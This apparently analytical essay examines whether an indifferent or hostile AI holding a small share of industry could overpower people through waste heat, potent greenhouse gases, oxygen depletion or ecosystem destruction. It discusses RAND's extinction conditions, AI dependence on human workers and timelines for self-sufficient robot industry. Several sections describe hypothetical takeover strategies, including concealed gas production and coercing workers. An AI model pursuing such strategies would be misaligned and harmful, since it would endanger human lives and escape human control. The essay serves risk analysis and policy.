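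They could also raise the limit by reflecting sunlight, for instance with a haze of fine particles high in the atmosphere. Reflecting 1% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would cancel the heat from 1.2×10^15 watts of industry. Cancelling ten times that much heat would dim the light that crops need. Each doubling of industry adds as much heat as all the earlier doublings together, so such measures would allow a few more doublings at most.

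### Solar power, farmland and food

The heat that industry adds to the Earth depends on the source of its energy as well as the amount. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion release energy that was stored in matter, and power beamed down from satellites brings in energy from sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that was arriving anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe".

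Solar power also adds heat, because panels are darker than most of the ground they cover. The extra heat equals the light the ground used to reflect minus the light the panel reflects. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it. Over bright desert that reflected 35%, the panel adds 1.25 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Over farmland that reflected 20%, it adds half a unit, and over dark forest it adds almost nothing. A nuclear power station releases about three units. Industry could therefore use at least twice as much electricity from solar as from nuclear power before reaching the heat limit, and more still if panels reflected the wavelengths they cannot use.

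Land becomes the tighter constraint. Binder calculates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6×10^15 watts, or 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, matching today's energy use would take about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Spain. Supplying power equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would take 30 million square kilometres, a fifth of all land. Deserts, bare rock and other barren ground outside the ice sheets cover about 28 million. Industry's energy use could therefore double nearly six times before panels had to spread onto farms, forests or other land where plants grow, provided the power could be stored and carried far enough.

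Minerals would not stop this expansion. According to Binder, at about 10^14 watts the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, but seawater contains more iodine and other designs could do without caesium. He expects copper to run short only after panels have covered most of the land.

Food takes a lot of land because plants store little of the light that reaches them. At the world's average yield of about 3.5 tonnes per hectare, a square kilometre of wheat provides enough energy for about 1,400 people, if they eat nothing else and waste nothing. Feeding 8.2 billion people this way would take about 6 million square kilometres. Farmers use about 16 million for crops and twice that for grazing, because people want meat and a varied diet, and some crops become fuel or rot. The cropland receives about 3×10^15 watts of sunlight, while food supplies people with about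 10^12 watts.

People could therefore give up more than half of the world's cropland before hunger became physically unavoidable, but they would have to eat a very plain diet and share the food perfectly, which the market would not do. A square metre of panels produces about 250 times as much energy as a square metre of wheat, so a landowner who did not care about food would have a strong reason to switch to panels. Such owners might cover flat, accessible fields near existing power lines before remote desert. Famine could then begin well before the sixth doubling, and long before the heat became dangerous. But a party that owned 1% of the land could not cause a famine this way unless it first bought or seized far more.

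Some published estimates of the Earth's capacity overlook these limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Shulman suggests that harvesting 5% or 10% of sunlight would give every person a million watts. For 8 billion people that is 8×10^15 watts, more than Binder's panels would yield if they covered all the Earth's land. Davidson and Hadshar write that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. But with fuels that add heat, people would be in mortal danger at less than a tenth of that level.

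### Boiling the oceans

People who warn about unchecked industry sometimes speak of boiling oceans. Nachtrieb and Smith give the volume of the oceans as 1.386 billion cubic kilometres, which is about 1.4×10^21 kilograms of water. Heating it to 100 °C would take about 5.5×10^26 joules, and turning it into steam would take another 3.2×10^27. Industry that used as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight would need about 1,000 years to supply that heat, even if none escaped into space. At 1% of absorbed sunlight it would need 100,000 years, and at today's energy use six million. These figures are rough, and they ignore the rise in boiling point that the growing weight of steam would cause.

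Heating the surface to 100 °C depends more on power than on total energy. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the "Kelvin limit" and place it about 14 doublings of power use away. Their calculation assumes the surface radiates straight into space. Including today's greenhouse effect would bring the limit about one doubling closer, to 2.2×10^17 watts.

They warn that the world could reach their limit in 67 years, but they get that figure only by applying the 15% annual growth of AI's electricity use to all the energy people use. AI took 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, roughly 50 gigawatts, and they project that it will not match all other electricity use until around 2050. If AI alone kept growing at 15%, it would take a little over a century to reach their limit. Even that assumes growth would continue through several doublings that people could not survive.

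A runaway greenhouse effect could start much earlier. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and the vapour blocks more of the heat escaping to space. Eventually the air holds so much vapour that further warming no longer increases the heat the planet gives off. If the planet takes in more heat than this maximum, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. Climate models generally place the threshold at 10% to 20% more heat than the Earth absorbs now, though they disagree about the effects of clouds and of dry regions, which let heat escape. Industry would reach that threshold by releasing 1.2 to 2.4×10^16 watts of heat, which is nine to ten doublings from today's level.

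Past the threshold, the Sun would supply most of the heat that evaporated the oceans. If incoming heat exceeded the ceiling by 10 watts per square metre, this would take more than 20,000 years. Harvests would fail and people would die of heat near the beginning of that process, so the boiling itself would not add to the danger for them.

It matters more for the machines. An indifferent AI could keep growing past the habitat limit, where people would have to stop, for roughly four to eight more doublings before the surface reached 100 °C. The earlier example of a hard limit for one side allowed just under seven. How many of the four to eight the AI could use depends on how much heat its computers and factories can withstand.

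### The waste heat of computing today

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports that waste heat now contributes negligibly to global warming compared with carbon emissions, but could cause up to about 1 °C of warming within a century if energy use keeps growing at its current rate.

In their second paper, Zhu and Zhu make the far more alarming claim that the Earth has already passed the heat threshold for long-term ecological stability, and that heat from human activity will cross critical limits in less than 6.5 years. They assume that 0.3 °C of warming remains before the 1.5 °C mark, which corresponds to 1.42×10^23 joules. To get the 6.5 years, they divide this by the 2.19×10^22 joules the Earth currently gains each year because it absorbs more energy than it radiates.

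The division is correct, but Zhu and Zhu describe the whole yearly heat gain as waste heat that has not escaped from the Earth. Most of the gain is heat from sunlight, trapped by greenhouse gases. All the energy people use in a year equals about 3% of the gain, and the electricity used for AI equals less than 0.01%. Apart from the effect on carbon emissions, switching off every computer tomorrow would barely change the date at which the world reaches 1.5 °C. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because risks increase with each fraction of a degree, and it is not a known point of collapse.

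Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. Computers would have to give off heat at an average of ten to twenty times the current rate from all human energy use over that period. They call AI's direct heat "currently a minor factor", and it would still be minor after 6.5 years of growth at 15%.

If industry doubled every year and ran entirely on coal until its power use reached 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, it would release about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twice what people have emitted since 1850. This would warm the Earth by about another 2 °C. Unlike the warming from waste heat, it would last for centuries after the factories shut down.

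## Whether the air, climate or ecosystems could be poisoned on purpose

An AI with a small share of the world's industry could poison the environment only if it prepared the attack before whoever controlled the rest stopped it. Its chances depend on how much material it would need, how long the damage would take and what people would notice in the meantime.

### Ordinary warming and stronger gases

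Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, examined such attacks in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

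Ordinary climate change failed this test because, even if an AI sped it up, people would move to wherever they could still live, even the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

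The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND's verdict that the gases were "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". RAND was less certain about AI's role, finding it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

Few other substances could do so much harm in such small amounts. The atmosphere weighs about 5×10^18 kilograms, so filling it with a poison at one part per million by mass would take 5 billion tonnes, more than twice the world's yearly steel output. A poison also has to reach people's lungs, and filters can stop it, whereas a greenhouse gas heats the planet whether or not anyone breathes it.

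A small attacker would still struggle to make a few hundred million tonnes. Industry now releases roughly a million tonnes of synthetic greenhouse gases a year, and the most potent ones are a small part of that. Suppose an AI owned chemical plants with 1% of the capacity of the world's plastics industry and used them only to make these gases. It would need nearly 70 years to make 300 million tonnes, or about six years if its capacity doubled every year. Both figures are generous to the attacker, because they assume that these gases are as easy to make as plastic.

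People would have a good chance of noticing such a release. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions of a banned gas, once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. That increase took years to detect, but releasing 300 million tonnes over a decade would add more than 2,000 times as much each year. The factories would also need so much raw material and electricity that suppliers and governments could notice.

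The heat would also take time to build up. Suppose the gases trapped an extra 30 watts per square metre, which is within the range where a runaway greenhouse effect might begin. With Zhu and Zhu's figure for the climate system's heat capacity, the Earth would warm by about one degree a year at first, and land would warm faster. Much of the tropics might become deadly within a decade or so. People would still have years to retaliate, move into shelters or try to cool the planet.

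Cooling the Earth would mean reflecting about an eighth of the sunlight it now absorbs, for as long as the gases lasted. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, warned of the main weakness of such schemes: if a war, a pandemic or a solar flare stopped the reflecting system, warming that would otherwise have taken decades would arrive within years. An enemy could also try to stop the system, so people would have to defend it for centuries.

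### RAND's four conditions and the reply

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity, and that its project would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

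The last condition matters because society would start to collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to kill the survivors without the power stations and repair crews it had relied on. Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The first condition does not apply to every kind of environmental damage. The report argued that nobody could release enough of these gases by accident, because whoever did it would have to hide the work from observers. This is reasonable while people run the world's industry and can shut down a plant. It does not cover an industry that has grown sixtyfold, whose waste heat alone could endanger people even if nothing intended to harm them.

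The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, objected to the whole test in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The group argued that an AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It also said RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods.

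One reader objected that this changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study methods of killing everyone, and another asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory is right that an AI could win without killing everyone. A tenth of the gases in the example above would trap about 3 watts per square metre, close to the effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. An AI might win concessions by threatening to double that effect, even though most people would survive it.

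But Rotterdam is a poor model for an AI with 1% of the world's resources. Germany was much larger than the Netherlands and its army had already broken through, so the bombing hastened the surrender of a country that was losing anyway. And if an AI took control by deception or force and destroyed the environment afterwards, people's need for breathable air would not have caused their defeat. The reply gives good reasons to fear loss of control, but little support for the claim that habitat asymmetry decides the contest. RAND has also treated loss of control as a danger in other work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for stronger safety cultures and systems designed to be secure from the start.

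### Using up the oxygen

Byrnes's examples of what unaligned AI might do to people included removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere, which holds about 1.2×10^18 kilograms of it. Each year people burn fuel containing roughly 10^13 kilograms of carbon, and burning the carbon and hydrogen in that fuel uses about 4×10^13 kilograms of oxygen. Other industrial uses are small by comparison; if all the steel made in a year rusted completely, it would take up about 2% as much. At today's rate, the oxygen would last about 30,000 years.

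People would be in trouble before all the oxygen was gone. Losing a third of it would take 10,000 years and would make breathing at sea level like breathing at about 3,300 metres, where millions of people already live. Losing half would take 15,000 years and would be like living at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town.

Fuel would run out long before then. Estimates put all the fossil carbon in the ground at around 10 trillion tonnes, including deposits that nobody could now mine at a profit. Burning all of it would use about 3% of the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would ruin the climate.

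Faster growth would shorten the timeline, but heat would still kill people before oxygen loss did. If oxygen use doubled every year, industry would have consumed a third of the supply after about 13 years. But waste heat would reach the top of the habitat limit by the ninth doubling, when industry would have used less than 2% of the oxygen. An industry running on solar or nuclear power would use almost no oxygen.

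Such an industry might even add oxygen. Iron, aluminium and silicon occur in nature mostly as oxides, and refining them with electricity can release the oxygen. Today's blast furnaces use coal, so the ore's oxygen leaves as carbon dioxide. Each tonne of iron refined electrically from common ore would release about 0.4 tonnes of oxygen. Increasing the atmosphere's oxygen by 1% would take 28 trillion tonnes of iron, about 14,000 years of steelmaking at today's rate.

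Letting metal rust would not remove oxygen overall either, because the attacker would first have to refine the metal, which would release as much oxygen as the rust later absorbed. Some rocks, such as basalt, contain iron that can still take up oxygen. Absorbing a third of the oxygen in the atmosphere this way would require crushing enough basalt to cover all the world's land about 80 metres deep.

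Killing the plants and plankton that produce oxygen would not suffocate people either. If photosynthesis stopped and all the dead matter and soil rotted, decay would use about 1% of the oxygen supply. Wagner (2026) wrote in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* that the remaining oxygen would last for hundreds of thousands of years. That estimate is about ten times too high if people kept burning fuel at today's rate, but the error hardly matters because people would starve within a few years.

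### What people need from ecosystems

Healthy ecosystems provide pollination, soil formation, flood control and rainfall regulation. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) judges that severe damage to the most important ecosystems would very probably cause water shortages, much smaller harvests and the collapse of fisheries. It considers a reasonable worst case for British security and does not predict human extinction.

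People can replace some of these services. Factories already make nitrogen fertiliser from air. Wind pollinates wheat, rice and maize, so if insects disappeared, people would lose much of their fruit and vegetables but a smaller share of their calories.

Rain is much harder to replace. Crops use more than 5,000 cubic kilometres of it a year, over 100 times what all the world's desalination plants can produce. Making that much fresh water from the sea would take about half of the world's present electricity, not counting the power needed to pump it inland. An economy that had doubled its power supply could supply that electricity, but it would need years to build the desalination plants and pipelines. No industry yet makes food in bulk without growing plants, and the UK assessment found that substitutes such as laboratory-grown and insect protein still need much research and investment. It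 called protecting ecosystems "easier, cheaper and more reliable".

Wagner, who works for the conservation group EcoResilience Initiative, argued that ecosystem collapse alone would leave survivors. Wagner estimated that each basic ecosystem service needs between one and 20 species in any one place. Multiplying by the number of different habitats worldwide, 85 to 500, gave a total of 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most about 1% of those alive today. At current extinction rates, losing the other 99% would take thousands of years. Wagner also pointed to places that had lost almost everything, such as land devastated by volcanic eruptions or the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam. Neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse, and the damaged ones tended to recover within 40 to 80 years.

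Wagner acknowledged that the species count is rough. It omits some services, as well as species that the essential ones depend on, and Wagner offered it as enough for "a handful of humans" rather than for billions. The volcanoes and battlefields are also weak evidence about a global attack. They recovered partly because seeds and animals returned from healthy land nearby, and a global attack might leave no such land.

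Wagner's other example, the Netherlands, has lost most of its natural biodiversity and is among Europe's richest countries. But the Dutch can buy food and animal feed from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do in a shortage. A rich country may depend heavily on such trade. According to the UK assessment, Britain imports 40% of its food, and British officials doubted that the country could stay fed if countries began competing for scarce supplies.

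Kemp, who studies societal collapse, thought nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could end in human extinction. He criticised other researchers for answering an easier question, such as whether farming would remain possible somewhere, and the same criticism applies to counting species. He thought no single hazard is likely to kill everyone, but one crisis can set off others. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with little sign of breakdown, but a similar drought later coincided with a lasting crisis, when war and inequality had already weakened the city. Kemp also cited research suggesting that larger ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely, which counts against Wagner's reliance on small, local disasters. Even so, he thought people probably could not destroy the whole biosphere.

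For an AI in a contest with people, damaged ecosystems would therefore be more useful for dividing and impoverishing its opponents than for killing them all. The AI would have to wait a long time for an ecosystem to collapse. According to the UK assessment, South East Asia's coral reefs would take about ten years to collapse once the process begins, the Amazon rainforest 50 to 100 years, and the Himalayan ecosystems 50 to 1,000 years, though most of these timings are rated low confidence. Ecosystems are already under strain. Human activity has exceeded seven of the nine limits that scientists proposed for keeping the Earth stable, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025).

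Another concern is mirror organisms, hypothetical living things built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror organisms could endanger other living things, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The United Nations University describes the fear that they could spread in people and the environment while escaping the checks that normally restrain microbes, and it has called for a global forum to agree on red lines. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, while Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace runs a working group on policy. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found near-agreement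 among scientists that nobody should make mirror life, but wrote that preventing it was proving difficult. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that it could be created in ten to 30 years.

### Speed, warning and cost

Attacks on the air, climate and ecosystems would differ in how soon they hurt people and in what the attacker would have to give up.

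| Route | Time needed | Warning for people | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using up oxygen | Thousands of years at today's rate | Very long; heat comes first if industry grows fast | More industry than the Earth can cool |
| Adding carbon dioxide | Decades | Long | Low; cheap fuel may speed its growth |
| Adding potent greenhouse gases | Years to make, then about a decade of heating | Years, from factories and air samples | Years of output from a large chemical industry |
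| Destroying ecosystems | Ten to 1,000 years | Long; satellites show it | Little material, but access to land on several continents |

None of these attacks is both fast and hard to notice. A harmful organism that spread by itself might be both, but nobody can estimate the odds for an organism that does not exist. An attacker that released potent greenhouse gases would also heat the planet for its own machines, and it could not easily remove the gases.

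A party with 1% of the chemical industry would need nearly 70 years of output to make the gases today, but only about one year after industry had doubled six times. Its plants might also attract less attention among so many others. Air measurements would be as sensitive as they are now, but they detect a gas only after it has escaped. Vermeer recommended restricting globe-heating chemicals, whether the danger came from AI or from people. The restrictions would protect people best if governments began enforcing them and inspecting plants before industry started to double every year.

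## What AI systems themselves need from the Earth and from people

No AI system in 2026 could meet RAND's last condition, the ability to keep operating without people. As long as AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips, they also depend on the Earth staying habitable for people.

### What keeps today's AI running

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain the AI systems now in use. Nobody has counted them, and she called for someone to try.

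The people AI systems need include power station staff and the crews who repair power lines. A data centre usually has batteries and diesel generators, but these last hours or days unless someone delivers more fuel. It also needs constant cooling, and if the pumps stop, the chips must shut down within minutes. Many data centres evaporate fresh water for cooling, though closed-loop systems use much less.

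Making new chips takes people in many countries. Miners dig very pure quartz, and firms make silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, builds all the machines that print the finest patterns on those wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, which other firms then combine with memory. Bad weather can interrupt this work. TSMC brought in water by truck during a drought in 2021, and in 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in North Carolina that supply most of the purest quartz.

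The International Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that late grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centres. These shortages make expansion hard, but an AI that only needed to survive could manage with far fewer chips. If people died, their phones and homes would stop competing with it for memory and power, though it could not replace their labour.

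### The AI Impacts argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, once compared defeat by a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI that did this today would probably doom itself too. The power grid would fail without people to run it. The graphics processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

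An AI might be able to work out the missing skills, but AI Impacts argued that the AI could not be sure of them without practice. It also argued that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice its hidden goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the engineers to work for it, but it would need the right people in many countries and companies.

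One reader objected that the post overstated the AI's difficulties by ignoring obvious partial solutions. For example, a few robots could connect salvaged chips to rooftop solar panels, which last 25 years or more, and build more robots from scrap. If each chip worked for five to seven years and did not decay in storage, the AI could run a tenth of its salvaged chips at a time and have 50 to 70 years to build a crude chip factory, which would not have to match TSMC's costs or speed.

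This makes "suicide" too strong a word for an AI that already has capable robots. It would still be gambling on untested skills and would lose most of its computing power when the grid failed. The argument also applies only to an AI that cares about its future. AI Impacts acknowledged that some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI without long-term goals might do something similar.

### A machine industry without people

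In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described what an AI population would have to do to keep copying itself after every human had died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, build new power stations and more robots, and find substitutes for materials that ran out. Cotra added that the population might also have to adapt to heat and pollution from its own factories.

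She thought it more likely than not that a population like this would exist within ten years, and possible within five. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Their main disagreement is about robots. Lee argued that robot hands cannot match the touch and precision of human hands, and that a robot is uneconomic if its elbow motor wears out every week. He expected companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheaper specialised machines and hire people for the rest. Those people would have to be in particular places, such as a mine in Chile, so even the small share of work left to them would require a large workforce. He also thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks.

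Cotra thought that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. Chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so she expected companies to train AI on the unwritten skills of the factories' engineers. She thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

By late 2026 factories were making many more humanoid robots, but few of them were doing useful work. Manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that manufacturing accounted for only 13% of shipments in the first half of the year and warehouses for 5%. Many of the other robots perform, guide visitors or collect training data. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder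 of one robotics company, who estimated that the number working was in the low thousands. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes one of the larger industrial plans, which would put up to 1,000 in warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double shipments every year, they will have shipped more than 25 million by the end of 2034. That would be enough to replace a workforce at the lower end of Cotra's guess, if each robot could replace one person. This growth is somewhat faster than the market research firm IDC (2026) expects, as it forecasts about 510,000 shipments in 2030 and doubling would give 800,000. Each robot could replace more than one person if it worked day and night, or less than one if it kept breaking down. Cotra's ten years therefore look possible on numbers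 alone, but it is harder to tell whether the robots will be able to repair a power station or one another. Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* describes an early step, in which simple machines grow and mend themselves using parts from other robots.

Humanoid robots may also not matter. Cotra thought a very intelligent AI might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Tracking shipments of humanoid robots would not help people anticipate this.

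### Heat, damp, dust and storms

A self-sufficient industry would still work better in some climates than in others. Chips leak more current as they get hotter, which wastes power. A common engineering rule is that every extra 10 °C halves the life of many electronic parts. Processors slow down or switch off at around 100 °C. Most data centres cool their machines with air at 18 to 27 °C, but some liquid-cooled computers can run on water as warm as 45 °C. People die after several hours in air at about 35 °C and 100% humidity, and often at lower temperatures.

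Warm weather also reduces the power supply. For each extra degree, solar panels lose about 0.3% to 0.4% of their output and gas turbines 0.5% to 0.8%. Ten degrees of warming would therefore reduce output by 3% to 8%. An industry that doubled every year would make up the loss in about six weeks, while the same warming would make many inhabited regions deadly for people.

Moisture and oxygen corrode metal contacts, and oxygen feeds fires. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed cylinder of 864 servers, filled with dry nitrogen, off the Orkney Islands. Over two years, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft's engineers thought two of the main reasons were the nitrogen and the absence of people, who bump into equipment.

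Dust clogs filters and covers solar panels. In 2018, a dust storm ended the mission of Opportunity, a solar-powered rover that had operated on Mars for more than 14 years. Floods and high winds damage power lines no matter who owns them. A solar storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

People and machines both do best in a cool, calm climate with plenty of clean water, but they differ in how far conditions can change before they fail. Only people need oxygen and food, and machines would last longer in an atmosphere that would suffocate us.

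### Lovelock's cool Earth

James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia theory that living things help keep the Earth habitable, thought this overlap would prevent conflict. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted an age of electronic beings far more intelligent than people. In an extract from the book, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that "initially at least" these beings would need people and all other organic life to keep the Earth cool. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and plants offset the added heat by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

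In another extract, *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock set an upper limit of 47 °C for the Earth's average surface temperature. Above that, he argued, water vapour would drive irreversible heating until steam hot and dense enough to dissolve rock covered the surface, and even silicon-based intelligence could not survive those conditions. He thought it very unlikely that the Earth would get that hot in the imaginable future.

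Lovelock was right that machines would not want a boiling planet, but his argument gives them little reason to protect living things during a contest with people. The Sun brightens by only about 1% every 100 million years. If all plants died, rotting vegetation and soil would release two to three times as much carbon as the air now holds, which would warm the Earth by several degrees over decades or centuries. People would starve long before that, but computers could keep running. An AI could also cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight.

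The 47 °C figure is also doubtful as a limit for machines. Lovelock connected it with the heat that people and their cells can bear, and some living things can bear more. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes research on a grass that survives 65 °C with the help of a fungus. The earlier calculation showed that the oceans would take thousands of years to evaporate, and machines might have moved or changed by then.

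Still, such a limit would reduce what an indifferent AI could gain. If the greenhouse effect stayed as it is now, industry would have to release about 6×10^16 watts to raise the average temperature to 47 °C, which is three to six doublings beyond the habitat limit. If the usual climate feedbacks continued that far, 2×10^16 watts would be enough, which is one to four doublings beyond it. In the earlier example of a hard limit for people, an AI that could grow for only one more doubling would end up with half of all industry, and one that could grow for four would end up with about 94%. The machines' own need for cooling therefore protects people's share only if machines must stop growing almost as soon as people do. Because the oceans warm slowly, a fast-growing industry could also pass its own limit decades before the full warming arrived.

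### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, are much more pessimistic than Lovelock. *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises their theory that evolution would push self-sufficient machines to expand until they made the Earth uninhabitable for living things, whatever goals their builders had given them. They conclude that the only safe course is not to build such machines.

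*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the argument in nine steps. No system can predict all the effects of its actions, and machines that learn, repair and copy themselves will change in ways that even a superintelligent AI does not foresee. Some changed parts will be better at growing and will spread. The fifth step is that preventing this would take more control than any system could have. Parts that serve their own growth would then gradually replace those that serve the original goals. Because machines and living things have incompatible physical needs, the machines' growth would eventually destroy all life.

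Factories can maintain the conditions machines need without imposing them on the environment outside, a distinction that the claim about incompatible needs misses. Roman Yen's summary of Landry, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, contrasts carbon chemistry, which mostly happens between −100 and 500 °C, with silica chemistry, which happens between 500 and 3,000 °C. Yet people already melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C in furnaces near towns, and the summary also notes that computers work better in the cold. A machine that lasts longer without oxygen can sit in a sealed room full of nitrogen, which is far easier than removing 10^18 kilograms of oxygen from the air. The stronger reason to expect conflict is scale, because a large enough industry will overheat the Earth and cover farmland whatever its chemistry.

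Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends most on its fifth step, which the essay says is beyond its scope to prove. Critics point out that engineers often use backups to keep errors very rare, and that error-correcting codes can copy information so accurately that evolution has almost no variation to act on. Supporters reply that backups suit an aircraft whose software stays the same, but a learning machine keeps changing in ways its safeguards were not designed to handle.

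That reply gives a good reason to expect errors, but not to expect every attempt to correct them to fail. A group of machines that began to expand on its own would need power and factories, and a larger population of aligned AI could notice and stop it. The theory also gives no timescale. If the drift took a million years, people could use most of that time to prepare.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues more modestly that where AI systems compete and vary, selfish ones are likely to spread at the expense of those that put people first. This argument does not depend on control being impossible, and it allows that people could change how the systems compete. Landry and Ellen's theory, if true, would make the strategy-stealing assumption irrelevant in the long run, because the AI systems serving people would eventually stop serving them. The theory gives little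 basis for predicting who would win before then.

### The balance before machines can manage alone

AI systems' need for human workers protects people from poisoning much more than from neglect. An AI could prepare a poison while it still relied on human engineers, but using it would mean losing them. Neglect becomes dangerous only after industry has grown many times over, and growth that fast would probably require machines that could already do nearly all the work, so the AI would by then have little need for human workers.

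Until machines can manage without people, people have the stronger threat. They can cut off power and stop supplying chips, and humans survived for most of their history without electricity or chips. But a general shutdown would also disable the AI systems working for people and the services that now depend on them. People would do better with controls that let them disconnect particular data centres, provided they could tell which ones a hostile AI was using.

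An AI's need for workers also protects only some people. Tens of millions of workers is less than 1% of the world's population. An AI would also have to keep alive their families and the people who grow their food, but it could still threaten regions that contributed little to its supplies. If automation reduced the number of workers it needed to a few thousand, an AI might bribe or coerce them and shelter them from the damage outside. For this reason, Cotra wanted researchers to track how many people AI systems need, and she warned that AI could take control while it still relied on people for physical work.

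The deterrent may disappear without any AI planning it. Cotra expects companies to automate the supply chain within a couple of years of being able to, because automation would save each company money or let it make more chips. Governments could slow this by requiring human staff for some essential job, such as maintaining the machines that print chips. The requirement would have to apply in every country that could make the chips, and it would cost more as robots got better at the job.

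## What ignoring or destroying an environment has gained

American manufacturers spent about $27 billion on pollution control in 2005, according to the US Census Bureau. This was about 0.6% of the value of the goods they shipped, so a factory owner who broke every pollution rule without penalty would have saved little more than half a cent per dollar of sales. If keeping the Earth livable always cost so little, an AI that did not care about the environment would gain almost nothing by ruining it.

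### What pollution rules cost

The cost to the whole economy is also small. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, would cost about $65 billion in 2020, or 0.3% of national output. It expected them to prevent about 230,000 early deaths that year.

Such totals leave out the goods that firms stop making and the factories they decide not to build. Dale Jorgenson and Peter Wilcoxen (1990) tried to include these losses by modelling the whole US economy. They found that environmental rules slowed growth by 0.19 percentage points a year between 1973 and 1985. In the earlier growth model, an AI that started with 1% of industry and avoided a slowdown of that size would have as much industry as people after about 2,400 years.

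Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) reviewed the research on how environmental rules affect competition between firms. They concluded that strict rules only slightly reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

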